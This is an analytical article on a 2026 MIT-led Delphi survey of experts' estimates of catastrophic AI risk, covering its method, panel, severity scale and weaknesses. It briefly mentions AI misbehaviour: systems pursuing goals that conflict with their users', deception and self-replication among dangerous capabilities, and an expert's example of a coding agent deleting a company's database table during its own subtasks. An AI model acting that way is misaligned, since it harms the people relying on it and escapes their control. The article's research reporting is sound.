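# The 2026 MIT-led survey of 272 experts on catastrophic AI risk

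## What the survey was and what it reported

In late 2025, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland asked 272 specialists in artificial intelligence (AI) risk how much harm AI might do by late 2030. The survey covered 24 risk categories, from discrimination and fraud to AI systems that pursue their own goals. For each category, the specialists who said they knew it estimated the chance of a catastrophic outcome, such as more than 1 million deaths, at least $100 billion in losses or the collapse of democracy worldwide. The average estimate was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 categories.

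The 10% applies to each of the 18 categories separately, not to AI as a whole. It covers the five years from September 2025 to September 2030 and assumes a business-as-usual scenario, in which organizations and governments add no new AI-specific mitigation. In a second scenario, where they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, the average stayed above 10% for five categories and was at least 5% for all 24. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the project's results site, gives the threshold as "at least" 10% in one place and "more than" 10% in another.

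Some accounts have misreported the result. The headline of International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026) continues with "One In Five Think It Could Develop Dangerous Capabilities". The experts who rated the category "dangerous capabilities" put the chance of a catastrophe from it at a little over 20% on average. That average doesn't show how many of them expected one, because it would be about the same if everyone answered 20% or if a fifth were nearly certain and the rest saw no danger. The headline also misstates what the experts were estimating, which was the chance of a catastrophe and not whether AI would acquire the capabilities.

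The universities' publicity is also imprecise in places. In the University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026), Michael Noetel, one of the researchers, describes the finding as at least a 10% probability of catastrophic outcomes "from AI". This sounds like an estimate for AI as a whole, which the researchers never asked for. The same release lists governance failure among the experts' top priorities, although it is not one of the five categories from which they expected the most severe harm.

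### Who ran the study, and why they wanted a ranking

Alexander Saeri, Jess Graham, Michael Noetel, Peter Slattery and Neil Thompson ran the study. Thompson directs MIT FutureTech, an interdisciplinary group attached to MIT's business school and its computer science laboratory, and Slattery is a research scientist there. The other three are affiliated with both FutureTech and the University of Queensland's School of Psychology. The team collected answers in three rounds, in September, October and November 2025. The working paper, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, came out on 3 June 2026 with an MIT Sloan press release, *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026).

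The paper has 188 authors because many of the experts surveyed also signed it. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the work. The bank reviewed the design but, according to MIT, did not influence how the researchers collected, analysed or reported the data. Two of the bank's employees are co-authors. MIT Sloan says nobody with competing interests took part in the design or analysis.

Earlier surveys mostly asked experts about AI risk as a whole, such as the chance that AI leads to human extinction. A single number like that is of little use to regulators or company risk officers. They have limited budgets and need to know which of many possible problems to deal with first, who could be harmed and who should act.

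The same team had already compiled the list of problems in *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), a database meant to gather every published classification of AI risks, which they have kept updating. They searched academic databases in April 2024, followed up citations and reference lists, and asked experts for suggestions, which gave them 17,288 records. They screened 7,945 of these, using software that estimates when further reading is unlikely to turn up anything relevant, and found 43 usable documents. Later recommendations brought the total to 74 by the end of 2025. From these they extracted 1,725 separately described risks.

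The researchers sorted the extracted risks using an existing classification, changing its categories wherever the risks fit poorly. The revised classification has seven domains and 24 categories, and it covers 1,506 of the 1,725 extracted entries. The rest were too vague to place or did not describe a risk.

Slattery and colleagues did not record in the Repository how likely or how severe each risk was, and they called for research on both. The number of documents that mention a risk would have been a poor measure of its importance. The average document covered only 8 of the 24 categories, and only 7% of documents dealt with risks that arise when many AI systems interact, which may be because those risks are minor or only because they are new. The survey is the team's attempt to measure importance by asking people who work on these problems.

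### The 24 categories

The survey took over the Repository's categories and definitions, and gave most of the categories shorter names.

| Domain | Risk categories |
|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Discrimination; toxic content; unequal performance across groups |
| Privacy and security | Loss of privacy; AI security vulnerabilities |
| Misinformation | False information; loss of consensus reality |
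| Malicious actors and misuse | Disinformation and influence; weapons and cyberattacks; fraud and scams |
| Human–computer interaction | Overreliance and unsafe use; loss of human agency |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Power centralization; inequality and unemployment; devaluation of human effort; competitive dynamics; governance failure; environmental harm |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | AI misalignment; dangerous capabilities; lack of capability or robustness; lack of transparency; AI welfare; multi-agent risks |

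Loss of consensus reality means that personalized AI-made misinformation leaves people without a shared picture of the facts. Competitive dynamics refers to a race between AI developers or states, in which the pressure to be first makes the release of an unsafe system more likely. AI misalignment refers to systems that act against the goals or values of the people who design or use them.

The survey was poorly suited to assessing AI welfare, the treatment of AI systems that might be capable of feeling. Its severity scale measured harm to people and institutions but not to AI systems, and the experts' comments showed that they had understood the question in different ways. The researchers left the category out of their figures and warned against taking its low ratings to mean that the experts considered the issue unimportant.

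Two overlapping categories, "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks", both sit near the top of the panel's ranking. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people using AI to write malware, to develop autonomous, chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or to cause mass harm with weapons. "Dangerous capabilities" covers what an AI system is able to do, including weapons development, hacking, deception, persuasion, political strategy, AI research and self-replication. These capabilities may cause harm through a malicious person, a misaligned system or a malfunction. A terrorist using a chatbot to help make a pathogen belongs in both categories.

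False information and disinformation are also similar categories. False information covers AI systems that mislead people inadvertently, while disinformation covers deliberate campaigns. MIT Sloan makes the distinction less clear by describing the first category as the creation and spread of "sophisticated" false information, which sounds deliberate.

How much this overlap matters depends on how the numbers are used. The team's own documents are inconsistent about whether the categories overlap. The researchers say they chose this classification partly because its designers meant the categories to be mutually exclusive, so that the experts would be rating clearly distinct risks. But Slattery and colleagues state that the domains are not mutually exclusive and that some risks span several of them. The researchers also acknowledge the overlap in their list of the survey's limitations.

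The second description is more accurate. Competitive dynamics and governance failure, for example, cause most of their harm through other categories. If a hurried developer released a system that then helped someone attack a power grid, an expert could reasonably count the disaster under competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, dangerous capabilities and governance failure. Readers can still compare the categories one by one if they remember that some disasters fall under more than one. However, MIT Sloan reports that the researchers warned against combining the separate probabilities into an overall figure.

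### The questions and the two scenarios

The researchers wanted to know how severe each risk is, who is vulnerable to it, and who is responsible for addressing it.

To rate severity, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels, from negligible to catastrophic. An expert could therefore answer that a risk would probably do moderate damage but had a small chance of causing disaster. The headline probabilities of catastrophe are the average percentages experts assigned to the top level.

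The questions on vulnerability covered 14 sectors of the economy and seven kinds of actor, including AI developers, users and the public. The questions on responsibility covered the same seven actors. Broadly, the panel judged users and the public most exposed, and the developers of general-purpose AI and governance actors (governments, regulators and standards bodies) most responsible. A separate question, open to the whole panel, asked experts to pick the three risks that concerned them most.

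The researchers did not ask which countermeasures work or what they cost, so the ranking is based on how dangerous the risks look. A mid-ranked risk could still be the best place to spend money if it is cheap to fix.

Experts estimated severity twice, once for each scenario. Business as usual "assumes organizations & governments continue their existing practices" without additional mitigation specific to AI, so whatever safety testing, regulation and law enforcement existed in September 2025 would continue. The University of Queensland describes the scenario as one in which "no action is taken to reduce risk", which sounds bleaker than the one the experts were given. The definition leaves unclear whether a law passed by September 2025 but not yet in effect would count as existing practice.

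The other scenario, pragmatic mitigations, assumes that organizations and governments make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to address the risks. The researchers deliberately kept this description short. They feared that if they specified, say, spending as a percentage of GDP, the experts would anchor on a number whose practical meaning was unclear even to specialists. Six experts who tested the survey beforehand took the phrase to mean realistic near-term measures, as intended. But one panel member may have pictured better content filters and another a licensing regime for AI developers, so some of the difference between the two sets of estimates will reflect what people imagined rather than what they believe mitigation can achieve.

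### What a Delphi study is

The researchers used the Delphi method, in which experts answer a questionnaire anonymously over several rounds. Between rounds, the organizers show everyone the spread of answers and the reasons given, and each expert may revise their answers. After the last round, the organizers combine the individual answers into a group result.

*An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) describes an early trial of the method at the RAND Corporation, a Californian research institute that advised the US Air Force. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, Dalkey and Helmer asked seven experts, four of them economists, how many Hiroshima-sized bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States. The first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000, and further rounds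 narrowed the range to 167–360. The report stayed secret for about ten years.

The spread of estimates had shrunk from a hundredfold to roughly twofold, but nobody could check whether the true number lay within the narrower range. Dalkey (1968) found in *Experiments in Group Prediction* that such narrowing is normal in Delphi studies. It does not prove accuracy, because people may drift towards the middle of the group.

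Testing accuracy requires questions with known answers. In *The Delphi Method*, Dalkey (1969) reported ten experiments in which university students answered some 350 almanac-type questions in groups of 11 to 30. More often than not, anonymous feedback moved the group's estimate closer to the truth, while face-to-face discussion moved it further away. Dalkey attributed the worse results from discussion to the influence of whoever talks most, irrelevant talk, and pressure to conform. The average error in the first round also grew with the spread of the answers, so a group that disagreed more was likely to be further off.

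The Delphi method appeals to people who study AI risk because the usual way of estimating a danger, counting how often it has happened, is of little use for events that have never occurred. Dalkey placed the material that decision-makers use on a scale from knowledge, which has strong evidence behind it, through opinion, which has some, to speculation, which has little or none. He saw Delphi as a tool for opinion, and wrote that it was hard to say how useful refined speculation would be to anyone.

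The 24 categories differ in how much past evidence experts can draw on. Cybercrime already causes measurable financial losses every year, which experts can use as a starting point for their estimates. Misalignment, dangerous capabilities and power centralization have no comparable record of past catastrophes, and the researchers found more disagreement among the experts on these risks.

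## Who the experts were and how the three rounds worked

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) sought people who knew about the harms AI can do, from research or from their jobs, rather than a random sample of people who work on AI. They emailed people from a database they had built from conference attendees, publication authors and professional referrals. They also asked participants to nominate colleagues, put out a public form on which experts could nominate themselves, and approached others through professional networks.

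The researchers invited 826 people by email or through nominations by colleagues, and 163 of them (20%) completed the survey. If all 163 are among the 272 panel members, the other 109 came through the public form or the networks, where the researchers could not count how many people saw the invitation.

To qualify, experts needed either at least two years in a relevant role or at least three substantive contributions to research on AI governance and risk. Relevant roles included jobs at AI research labs, government AI agencies and policy think tanks, and university posts with a focus on AI risk. Contributions could be peer-reviewed papers, policy documents or widely circulated preprints. Of the 272 experts, 269 had the two years' experience and three qualified through their publications alone. The team screened experts through questions at the start of the survey, so their qualifications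 were self-reported.

### Where the experts lived and worked

The panel came from 37 countries, but mostly from rich Western ones. Of the 211 experts who gave a region, 91 were in North America and 76 in Europe, or 79% together. Another 17 were in Asia, 15 in Oceania, six in the Middle East, three in Latin America and the Caribbean, two in Africa and one elsewhere. Saeri and colleagues give the 79% as a share of their sample, without mentioning that 61 people left the question blank. Depending on where those 61 live, the share of the full panel could be from 61% to 84%.

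Of the 227 experts who gave a type of employer, 102 worked at universities and 54 at other research organizations. Thirty worked at companies that do not build frontier AI (the most advanced models), 20 at other organizations, 12 in government and nine at frontier AI companies. People at universities and research organizations outnumbered everyone else by more than two to one, although MIT begins its description of the panel with risk practitioners from financial services and other large corporations.

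People at frontier companies know the most about unreleased models, but only nine were on the panel, so it had little access to that knowledge. The panel also held developers most responsible for dealing with the risks, and nine people could do little to put the developers' side of the argument. But a panel full of developers' employees would have had an obvious commercial interest in the answers.

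Men made up 68% of the 269 experts who gave a gender. Saeri and colleagues point out that this imbalance is common in AI, where some surveys have drawn 90% of their answers from men.

### Who rated which risk

Because experts rated only the categories they said they knew, the number of experts per category varied almost fivefold.

| Risk category | Experts | Risk category | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
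| Lack of transparency | 163 | Disinformation and influence | 96 |
| Governance failure | 155 | Fraud and scams | 93 |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 127 | Unequal performance across groups | 89 |
| Loss of human agency | 127 | Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 |
| AI misalignment | 125 | Power centralization | 80 |
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | False information | 71 |
| Loss of consensus reality | 112 | Competitive dynamics | 68 |
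| Overreliance and unsafe use | 111 | Inequality and unemployment | 66 |
| Multi-agent risks | 109 | Toxic content | 58 |
| Loss of privacy | 106 | Devaluation of human effort | 51 |
| AI security vulnerabilities | 103 | AI welfare | 48 |
| Discrimination | 100 | Environmental harm | 34 |

These figures add up to 2,296, or more than eight categories per expert. That average suggests that many people ticked every category they knew a little about, and the survey did not test their knowledge. Some of the overlap may reflect real expertise, since a technical researcher could well know about neighbouring subjects such as misalignment, transparency and robustness.

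It is misleading to attribute any single percentage to all 272 experts. Only 84 said they knew about weapons and cyberattacks, and only 34 about environmental harm, one of the five categories that stayed above 10% even with pragmatic mitigations. These counts are drawn from the whole panel, including the 58 people who left before the end, so even fewer may have rated a category in the last round. Saeri and colleagues counted a result as stable only if at least ten people had rated the category, and every category had more than ten raters.

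### What happened in each round

The experts filled in the survey online. They gave their first ratings in September 2025 and could add written explanations. They could revise their ratings in October and again in November, each time after seeing the previous round's results.

Experts had to make 38 entries to rate one category in full: ten percentages for severity, 14 scores for actors and 14 for sectors. An expert with eight categories had to make roughly 300. To reduce the work, the researchers filled in each expert's earlier answers, which the expert could keep or change. Of the 272 experts, 214 (79%) completed all three rounds. Saeri and colleagues do not report whether those who dropped out were more or less worried than those who stayed.

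Experts received feedback in three forms. They saw histograms of how many people had given each answer, each other's written comments in full, and an AI-written summary above the comments. In the third-round summary for AI misalignment, the views of experts who expected substantial to severe harm came first, and the views of those who doubted that AI systems have goals of their own came near the end. On whether pragmatic mitigations would be enough, the summary read "skepticism dominates." Below it were twelve comments on the experts' reasoning. 125 people had said they knew this category.

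A summary like this could influence people who do not open the comments, because whoever writes it decides which view comes first and which one "dominates". The researchers say they reviewed everything the language models produced, and at least some experts read the summaries critically. One quoted the line about AI lacking true goals and disagreed with it, giving the example of a coding agent that deletes a table from a company's database while working through its own list of subtasks. This expert counted that as an AI pursuing a goal in conflict with a human one, whatever is going on inside the system.

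Experts may have revised their severity estimates, which include the headline percentages, only once instead of twice. The paper's supplement has examples of feedback on vulnerability from rounds two and three, but examples of feedback on severity only from round three.

Saeri and colleagues also give no figures for how much the ratings moved between rounds. MIT FutureTech's public chart, *Severity × Likelihood*, covers only round three. The researchers have posted the study's data on the Open Science Framework, a public archive, but a reader of the paper cannot tell whether the average chance of catastrophe rose or fell after the experts saw each other's answers. This is a serious omission because that feedback is the main difference between a Delphi study and an ordinary survey.

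Some of the published comments explain why experts changed their ratings or kept them. One expert had rated schools and universities "minimally vulnerable" to multi-agent risks and moved to "highly vulnerable" after reading what others wrote. Another revised the severity rating for competitive dynamics, persuaded that several very bad scenarios begin with companies cutting corners on safety. Others kept their ratings, including one who still rated governance actors "minimally responsible" for fraud, arguing that a judge isn't responsible for crimes in the way a criminal is. Nearly all the published comments that report a change describe an increase. However, the researchers chose three to five comments per category for being representative, distinct, concrete and clear, so the comments can't be used to estimate how the whole panel's ratings changed.

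### What counted as agreement

For vulnerability and responsibility, Saeri and colleagues defined consensus by two conditions. At least 90% of answers had to lie within one point of the median (the middle answer when all are put in order) on the five-point scale, and a minimum share had to fall exactly on the median. The main text gives that share as more than 60%, but the supplement gives it as more than 50%.

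The difference could change results. Suppose that of 100 experts, 55 answer 4, 20 answer 3, 20 answer 5 and five answer 2. The median is 4 and 95% of the answers are within a point of it, so the group has reached consensus under the supplement's rule but not under the main text's. The chart captions give only the 90% condition. On that condition alone, a group split evenly between 3, 4 and 5 would count as agreeing, which the researchers say they wanted to rule out. They do not explain the discrepancy, so it is unclear which version produced the consensus labels in the paper.

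Delphi studies have no standard rule for consensus. *Guidance List for repOrting Bibliometric AnaLyses (GLOBAL)* (2026), a Delphi study on how to report statistical research about scientific publications, required 80% of answers to fall in the top three or bottom three points of a nine-point scale, and noted that 75% is a common threshold. The MIT study's 90% threshold is higher, but it applies to a larger share of the scale. The band around a median near the middle covers three of the five possible answers, compared with three of nine in GLOBAL. Most of the MIT rule's strictness therefore comes from its second condition, which has two versions.

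Researchers also differ on when to end the rounds. According to *Towards an Understanding of Developer Experience-Driven Transparency in Software Ecosystems* (2025), itself a Delphi study, they can stop when the experts agree, when the answers stop changing, or after a number of rounds fixed in advance. Saeri and colleagues considered testing whether answers had stopped changing, but decided against it because the test would be less transparent to report and harder for readers to interpret. Without such a test, it is unclear whether a fourth round would have changed the numbers again.

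The researchers set no consensus rule for severity. Such a rule counts how many people chose the same point, but the experts gave percentages spread over several severity levels. Making them pick a single level would have hidden how unsure they were. The researchers therefore report averages, which is sensible, but averages don't show agreement, so it would be false to summarize the headline result as "experts agree on a 10% chance of catastrophe." Saeri and colleagues write that the panel diverged sharply on how much probability to give to catastrophic outcomes.

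### Whether worried people were more likely to take part

The authors accept that experts who nominate themselves may be more concerned about AI than experts in general. People who worry about AI have more reason to spend hours on a survey about its dangers.

Their 20% response rate is good for this field, but it does not settle the question. AI Impacts, a group that regularly surveys AI researchers, reports in its *FAQ* a rate of 15% for its own 2023 survey and 4% for another large one. However, AI Impacts invited people who had published at six particular venues, which gave it a defined population to compare respondents with. The MIT team had no such population, and it has no response rate for the experts who came through the form and the networks.

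Survey results can depend heavily on who takes part. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a blog post on earlier surveys, describes one from 2012–2014. In that survey, people in philosophy of AI and other speculative fields put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at around 20%, while technical researchers put it at around 7%. People who think the subject is silly may also never return the questionnaire, according to the post.

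In the MIT survey, some of this selection happened before anyone volunteered, because the team looked for people whose work concerns the harms of AI. A machine-learning researcher who works on something else because they think those harms are exaggerated was less likely to be in the database.

This objection has limits. Fewer than half of the panel claimed to know about misalignment, and 100 claimed to know about discrimination, so it was not made up of people preoccupied with rogue AI. It also included sceptics. One expert wrote that lack of transparency has no meaningful consequences for society in itself, and that other categories already cover the harm it leads to. The most likely bias is towards people who take AI's harms seriously in general. This would raise the estimates for most categories together, so it gives more reason to doubt the 10% figures than the ranking.

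The Imagining the Digital Future Center, which studies the social effects of technology, was blunter about the same weakness in its own poll of about 250 experts. In *Being Human in 2035* (2025), it called the poll "nonscientific" because the sample was not random. A Delphi panel can be useful without being random because its purpose is to collect informed judgement, but its averages describe its members, not the profession.

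### Whether experts overrate their own field

The experts rated only the risks they knew about, so each estimate comes from people who have chosen to work on or read about that risk. Saeri and colleagues concede that such people may be especially concerned about it. They also cite research in which specialists often gave much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters did. They defend relying on specialists by arguing that a generalist could not tell 24 technical categories apart.

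The question that asked the whole panel for its top three concerns provides a partial check on whether experts favored their own fields. Weapons and cyberattacks came first and power centralization second. Both also rank near the top on severity, so their high positions don't depend entirely on the people who specialize in them. Overreliance and unsafe use came eighth as a concern among the whole panel but only 20th on severity among its own raters, the opposite of what favoring one's own field would produce.

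But this check applies only to the order of the risks. Experts gave probabilities only for categories they knew about, so the survey can't show whether, for example, the 34 people who rated environmental harm gave higher figures than the rest of the panel would have. Having a small group of outsiders rate every category would have shown this, though some of their answers would have been ill-informed.

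### Whether the feedback made people conform

Anonymity protects experts from a domineering colleague, but they can still feel pressure to conform when they see a histogram of the group's answers. An expert whose answer is far from the most common one may move towards it because someone made a good argument, or only because it is uncomfortable to be alone. Dalkey's early experiments showed that the range of answers tends to narrow in either case.

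*The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (1999), by Gene Rowe and George Wright, is the best-known review of whether the method improves accuracy. In 12 studies, Delphi groups were more accurate than groups whose separate answers were simply averaged, with no feedback. They were less accurate in two studies and tied in two. Compared with ordinary discussion groups, they were more accurate in five studies, less accurate in one and tied in two. This is decent evidence that feedback usually helps more than it hurts. But it comes largely from experiments with students on questions whose answers the researchers could check, so it is little help in judging estimates of unprecedented disasters.

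Two features of the MIT survey should have limited conformity. The experts saw reasons as well as numbers, and their previous answers were pre-filled, so keeping an answer was easier than changing it. But because of the pre-filling, the data can't distinguish an expert who reconsidered a rating and kept it from one who clicked past the page. The experts still disagreed sharply about catastrophe after three rounds, which also suggests that they did not simply conform. Comparing the first answers with the last would be a better test. If the averages barely moved, conformity can't explain the headline figures, but a large rise would need explaining.

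### Who paid for the study

Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which funded the survey, had some stake in the results. Banks use AI in their products, and the panel judged finance to be one of the most vulnerable sectors. A bank might also welcome the finding that the main responsibility lies with governments and the companies that build general-purpose AI, rather than with businesses that deploy it.

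The authors say the bank had no influence on the data or the analysis, but it did review the design. They do not say what the bank commented on, such as the choice of questions or the list of sectors, or whether they changed anything as a result. Still, nothing in the paper suggests that the bank steered the answers, and it could not have dictated the percentages that experts entered by reviewing the questionnaire.

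The two bank employees among the authors are Maziya Sarangpurwala and Michael Stern. The paper credits them with "investigation", as it does everyone outside the core team of five. The five core researchers declare no competing interests, but they acknowledge that some of the experts who signed the paper may work for organizations with a commercial or political stake in AI. The experts' affiliations include Credo AI and Trustible, which sell software for managing AI risk, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns to halt the development of superhuman AI.

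To guard against individual interests, the authors collected the ratings anonymously and reported them only in aggregate, a safeguard that MIT Sloan also cites. This limits the influence of any one person with an agenda, but it can't correct for an interest that many panel members share. People who make their living from AI risk have some reason, honest or not, to think the subject is important.

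## What counted as a catastrophe

The survey's severity scale had five levels, each described separately for ten areas of harm. Five of the areas were physical harm to people, financial loss, and damage to property, infrastructure and the environment. The other five were discrimination, toxic or malicious content, and harm to privacy, democratic norms, and human and civil rights. The table shows the levels for four of these areas.

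| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Minor violations at most | Contained breach of basic data at most |
| Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference, widespread misinformation campaigns | Breach affecting up to 1,000 people |
| Substantial | 1–99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression, undermining of institutions | Breach affecting up to 1 million people |
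| Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Breakdown of institutions, authoritarian takeover | Breach affecting over 1 million people, up to society-wide collapse of privacy |
| Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or existential threat to humanity | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in | Total surveillance state or global loss of privacy |

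An outcome was catastrophic if it reached the top severity level in any one area. According to MIT FutureTech, the researchers told experts to use the highest severity level if several types of harm were possible. A $100 billion loss with no deaths would therefore be catastrophic, and so would a pandemic that killed more than a million people. But the survey didn't add together harms in different areas. If AI caused $9 billion in losses, 900,000 deaths and an authoritarian takeover of one country, the outcome would be rated severe, not catastrophic.

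Some of the top-level descriptions are less precise than the headline examples suggest. MIT describes the intangible harms at this level as "civilization-scale", but a total surveillance state could exist in a single country. The infrastructure example is several countries without power for an unspecified time.

The top level also has no upper limit, so it covers everything from just over a million deaths to human extinction. The survey's catastrophic probabilities are therefore not estimates of the chance of extinction. Forecasting tournaments have used much stricter definitions of catastrophe. One expert, commenting on loss of consensus reality, suggested that the scale might need a level above catastrophic because wars and trade disputes can cost far more than $100 billion.

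### Where the scale came from

The ten areas come from a framework by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. Hoffmann and Frase (2023) wrote *Adding Structure to AI Harm* to provide a consistent way to sort reports of harm involving AI systems. They separated tangible harm, which outsiders can observe and verify, from intangible harm, which they usually can't.

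Hoffmann and Frase drew the distinction between tangible and intangible harm from their work with about 100 incidents. The people classifying the incidents disagreed more often about intangible harm. In one case, a Scottish soccer club's AI-powered camera kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball. Some people would call that an inconvenience, while others might say the referee or the fans suffered emotional distress. Hoffmann and Frase left the measurement of severity to future work, so their framework provided the areas of harm but not the levels.

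The levels come from Simon Mylius, who also co-wrote the survey paper. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes a tool that applies them to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI. A language model reads the reports on each incident and rates the harm in each of the ten areas. In spot checks, about 20% of incidents had a rating that differed from a human's by one or two points on the five-point scale. Disagreements were more common in areas where the levels are defined in words instead of numbers.

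Mylius built the scale to rate individual reported incidents. Saeri and colleagues adapted it to forecast the harm from a whole category of risk over five years, and this change causes several of the scale's problems.

### Why the financial threshold is $100 billion

In the draft survey, catastrophic financial loss began at $10 billion. The six experts who tested the draft, thinking aloud as they answered, said this was too low compared with the other levels. Saeri and colleagues raised it to $100 billion, both for this reason and because estimates of current damage from some risks already exceeded $10 billion a year and research on global catastrophic risks tends to use a minimum of at least $100 billion.

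The change brought the financial thresholds more into line with those for deaths. The substantial level begins at one death or $1 million, and the severe level at 100 deaths or $100 million, so both imply a rate of $1 million per death. The original catastrophic threshold implied only $10,000 per death. The new one, $100 billion, implies $100,000, which is still a tenth of the rate at the lower levels. Keeping the rate constant would require a catastrophic threshold of $1 trillion. These rates are implied by the rule that either deaths or financial losses can make an outcome catastrophic, and the researchers never proposed an exchange rate between the two.

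The $100 billion figure for the top level of financial loss also doesn't match its description, "economic collapse to global economic collapse". That amount is less than a thousandth of what the world economy produces in a year. Experts who relied on the description would have imagined something much worse than those who relied on the figure.

Raising the threshold also left a gap. Severe losses still ended at $10 billion, so an expert who expected a loss of $50 billion had no level to put it in. The property damage levels had the same gap. One expert asked in a comment which level to choose, and it's unclear what others did. Rounding such losses up to catastrophic would give a higher probability of catastrophe than rounding them down to severe.

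Saeri and colleagues acknowledge the gap, but decided that a sixth level would make the survey more demanding without making it much more precise. They could have closed the gap without adding one by extending the severe level to $100 billion.

### Whether benefits cancel out harm

One expert who rated inequality and unemployment called the question "severely flawed" because losses could reach the catastrophic level even if society as a whole were flourishing. In the expert's example, AI puts one million software engineers, each earning $100,000 a year, out of work for a year. Their lost pay comes to $100 billion, which is enough to count as catastrophic.

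Neither the severity question nor the scale specifies whether experts should estimate gross or net harm. In this example, the engineers' former employers save the same $100 billion in wages and may pass some of it on to customers as lower prices. An estimate of gross harm would count only the engineers' losses. An estimate of net harm would also subtract everyone else's gains, and the result might no longer count as a catastrophe.

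Gross harm is the more natural reading, because the question was about levels of harm, not AI's overall effect on welfare. It's also worth measuring, since people who lose their livelihoods are worse off even if others gain more. But gross financial harm is a poor match for the deaths at the same level, because a society can compensate unemployed engineers out of the savings, which it can't do for people who have died.

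Another expert asked what the harm should be compared with, using the example of a formula doctors use to estimate kidney function. Some versions overestimate it in certain groups of patients, who are then less likely to receive a transplant and more likely to die waiting for one. The alternative might be an expensive blood test that these patients' insurance doesn't cover. The expert wanted to know whether to count all the deaths that follow from using the formula, or only those beyond the number that would have happened without it.

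Unlike the survey's scale, Hoffmann and Frase's framework counts harm as AI harm only if it would not have occurred without the AI system's behaviour. In 2017, a driverless metro train crashed into a wall in Delhi because staff had not set the brakes after a maintenance check, so Hoffmann and Frase don't count the crash as AI harm.

This makes a large difference for risks that existed before AI. An expert who rated weapons and cyberattacks argued that attacks involving AI already cause catastrophic losses. Hoffmann and Frase's condition would exclude losses from any attack that would have succeeded without AI. The same question arises for fraud, discrimination and environmental harm, where AI adds to an existing problem.

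### One event or a five-year total

The salary example assumes that the expert adds separate layoffs together. A million engineers would probably lose their jobs in many layoffs, at different companies and in different months, and none of those layoffs would be a catastrophe by itself.

Experts estimated how likely each level of harm was "to occur from" a risk over the next five years. An expert could take this wording to mean either the worst single event in that period or all the harm combined.

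The published comments contain both readings. Comments on discrimination, false information, cyberattacks and fraud use $20 billion a year as the threshold for catastrophe, which is $100 billion spread over five years. The comments are anonymous, so one expert may have written all four. An expert commenting on AI security vulnerabilities instead counted incidents, and expected "frequent substantial incidents", some severe ones, and a low chance of a catastrophic one.

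Experts with the same forecast could give very different ratings, depending on which of these readings they use. If two experts both expect 1,000 cyberattacks over five years, each causing $100 million in damage, one who rates single events would put the harm on the border between substantial and severe, while one who adds them up would get $100 billion, a catastrophe.

Mylius designed the scale for individual incidents, which favours the single-event reading. According to MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, which uses an expanded version, the scale therefore does not capture harms that build up across many events, such as labor displacement. But the survey asked about several such risks, including inequality and environmental harm, for which a five-year total makes more sense. The researchers also seem to have had totals in mind. They rejected the $10 billion threshold partly because some risks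 cause more damage than that every year, which would be irrelevant if they were asking about single events.

Because losses are added up, an expert who believes AI-enabled scams already cost more than $20 billion a year should put the chance of a catastrophe close to 100%, even if they expect losses to get no worse. Another expert might give 10% because of a possible attack that empties bank accounts across a continent. The survey averaged answers like these, so a high figure may reflect large ongoing losses as well as fear of a sudden disaster. Actual losses from cybercrime and disasters therefore help in interpreting the results.

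A single death is enough to make harm substantial, so several experts who believed AI had already contributed to deaths gave negligible or minor harm little or no probability. One cited the suicide of a 16-year-old who had discussed his plans with ChatGPT. If experts count every such incident, a widely used technology probably could not stay below the substantial level for the five years from 2025 that the survey asked about.

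### Whether the levels match across areas

The rule that an outcome is catastrophic if it reaches the threshold in any one area works only if each level of harm is about equally bad in every area. Otherwise, an outcome could count as catastrophic merely because one area's threshold is easier to reach. Mylius writes that the scale does "not assert equivalence between harm levels across categories" and is meant to compare harms within each category.

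Several of the pairings are hard to defend. Systematic voter suppression is at the same level as 1–99 casualties. A data breach affecting slightly more than a million people is at the same level as an event that kills hundreds of thousands.

Authoritarian lock-in usually means a regime so entrenched that nobody can remove it. The survey gives it the same score as a disaster that kills 1 million people, though Saeri and colleagues themselves suggest it might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths. This is plausible if the regime lasts for generations, because it could then harm far more people than the disaster would. People who expect even entrenched regimes to fall eventually would rate it as less severe, and the survey can't determine which view is right.

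The experts may also have had different areas in mind when they rated the same risk. One expert rated power centralization by its effect on investors rather than on democracy, reasoning that large AI companies could squeeze out well-funded startups and cause losses between $100 million and $10 billion, which put the harm at the severe level. Another expert, rating the devaluation of human effort, counted deaths in crashes involving self-driving features. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have concentrated on the areas easiest to quantify, and that the thresholds may be easier to imagine for security threats than for gradual social change.

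The survey's ten areas of harm did not include psychological harm, which Hoffmann and Frase mention as a possible category. MIT has since added it to the incident tracker, along with epistemic harm and child sexual exploitation. Leaving psychological harm out of the survey could have lowered the ratings for overreliance on AI, where much of the concern is about emotional dependence. The researchers suggest that gaps in the scale may help explain why this risk ranked much higher among the panel's concerns than on severity.

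### AI systems and animals

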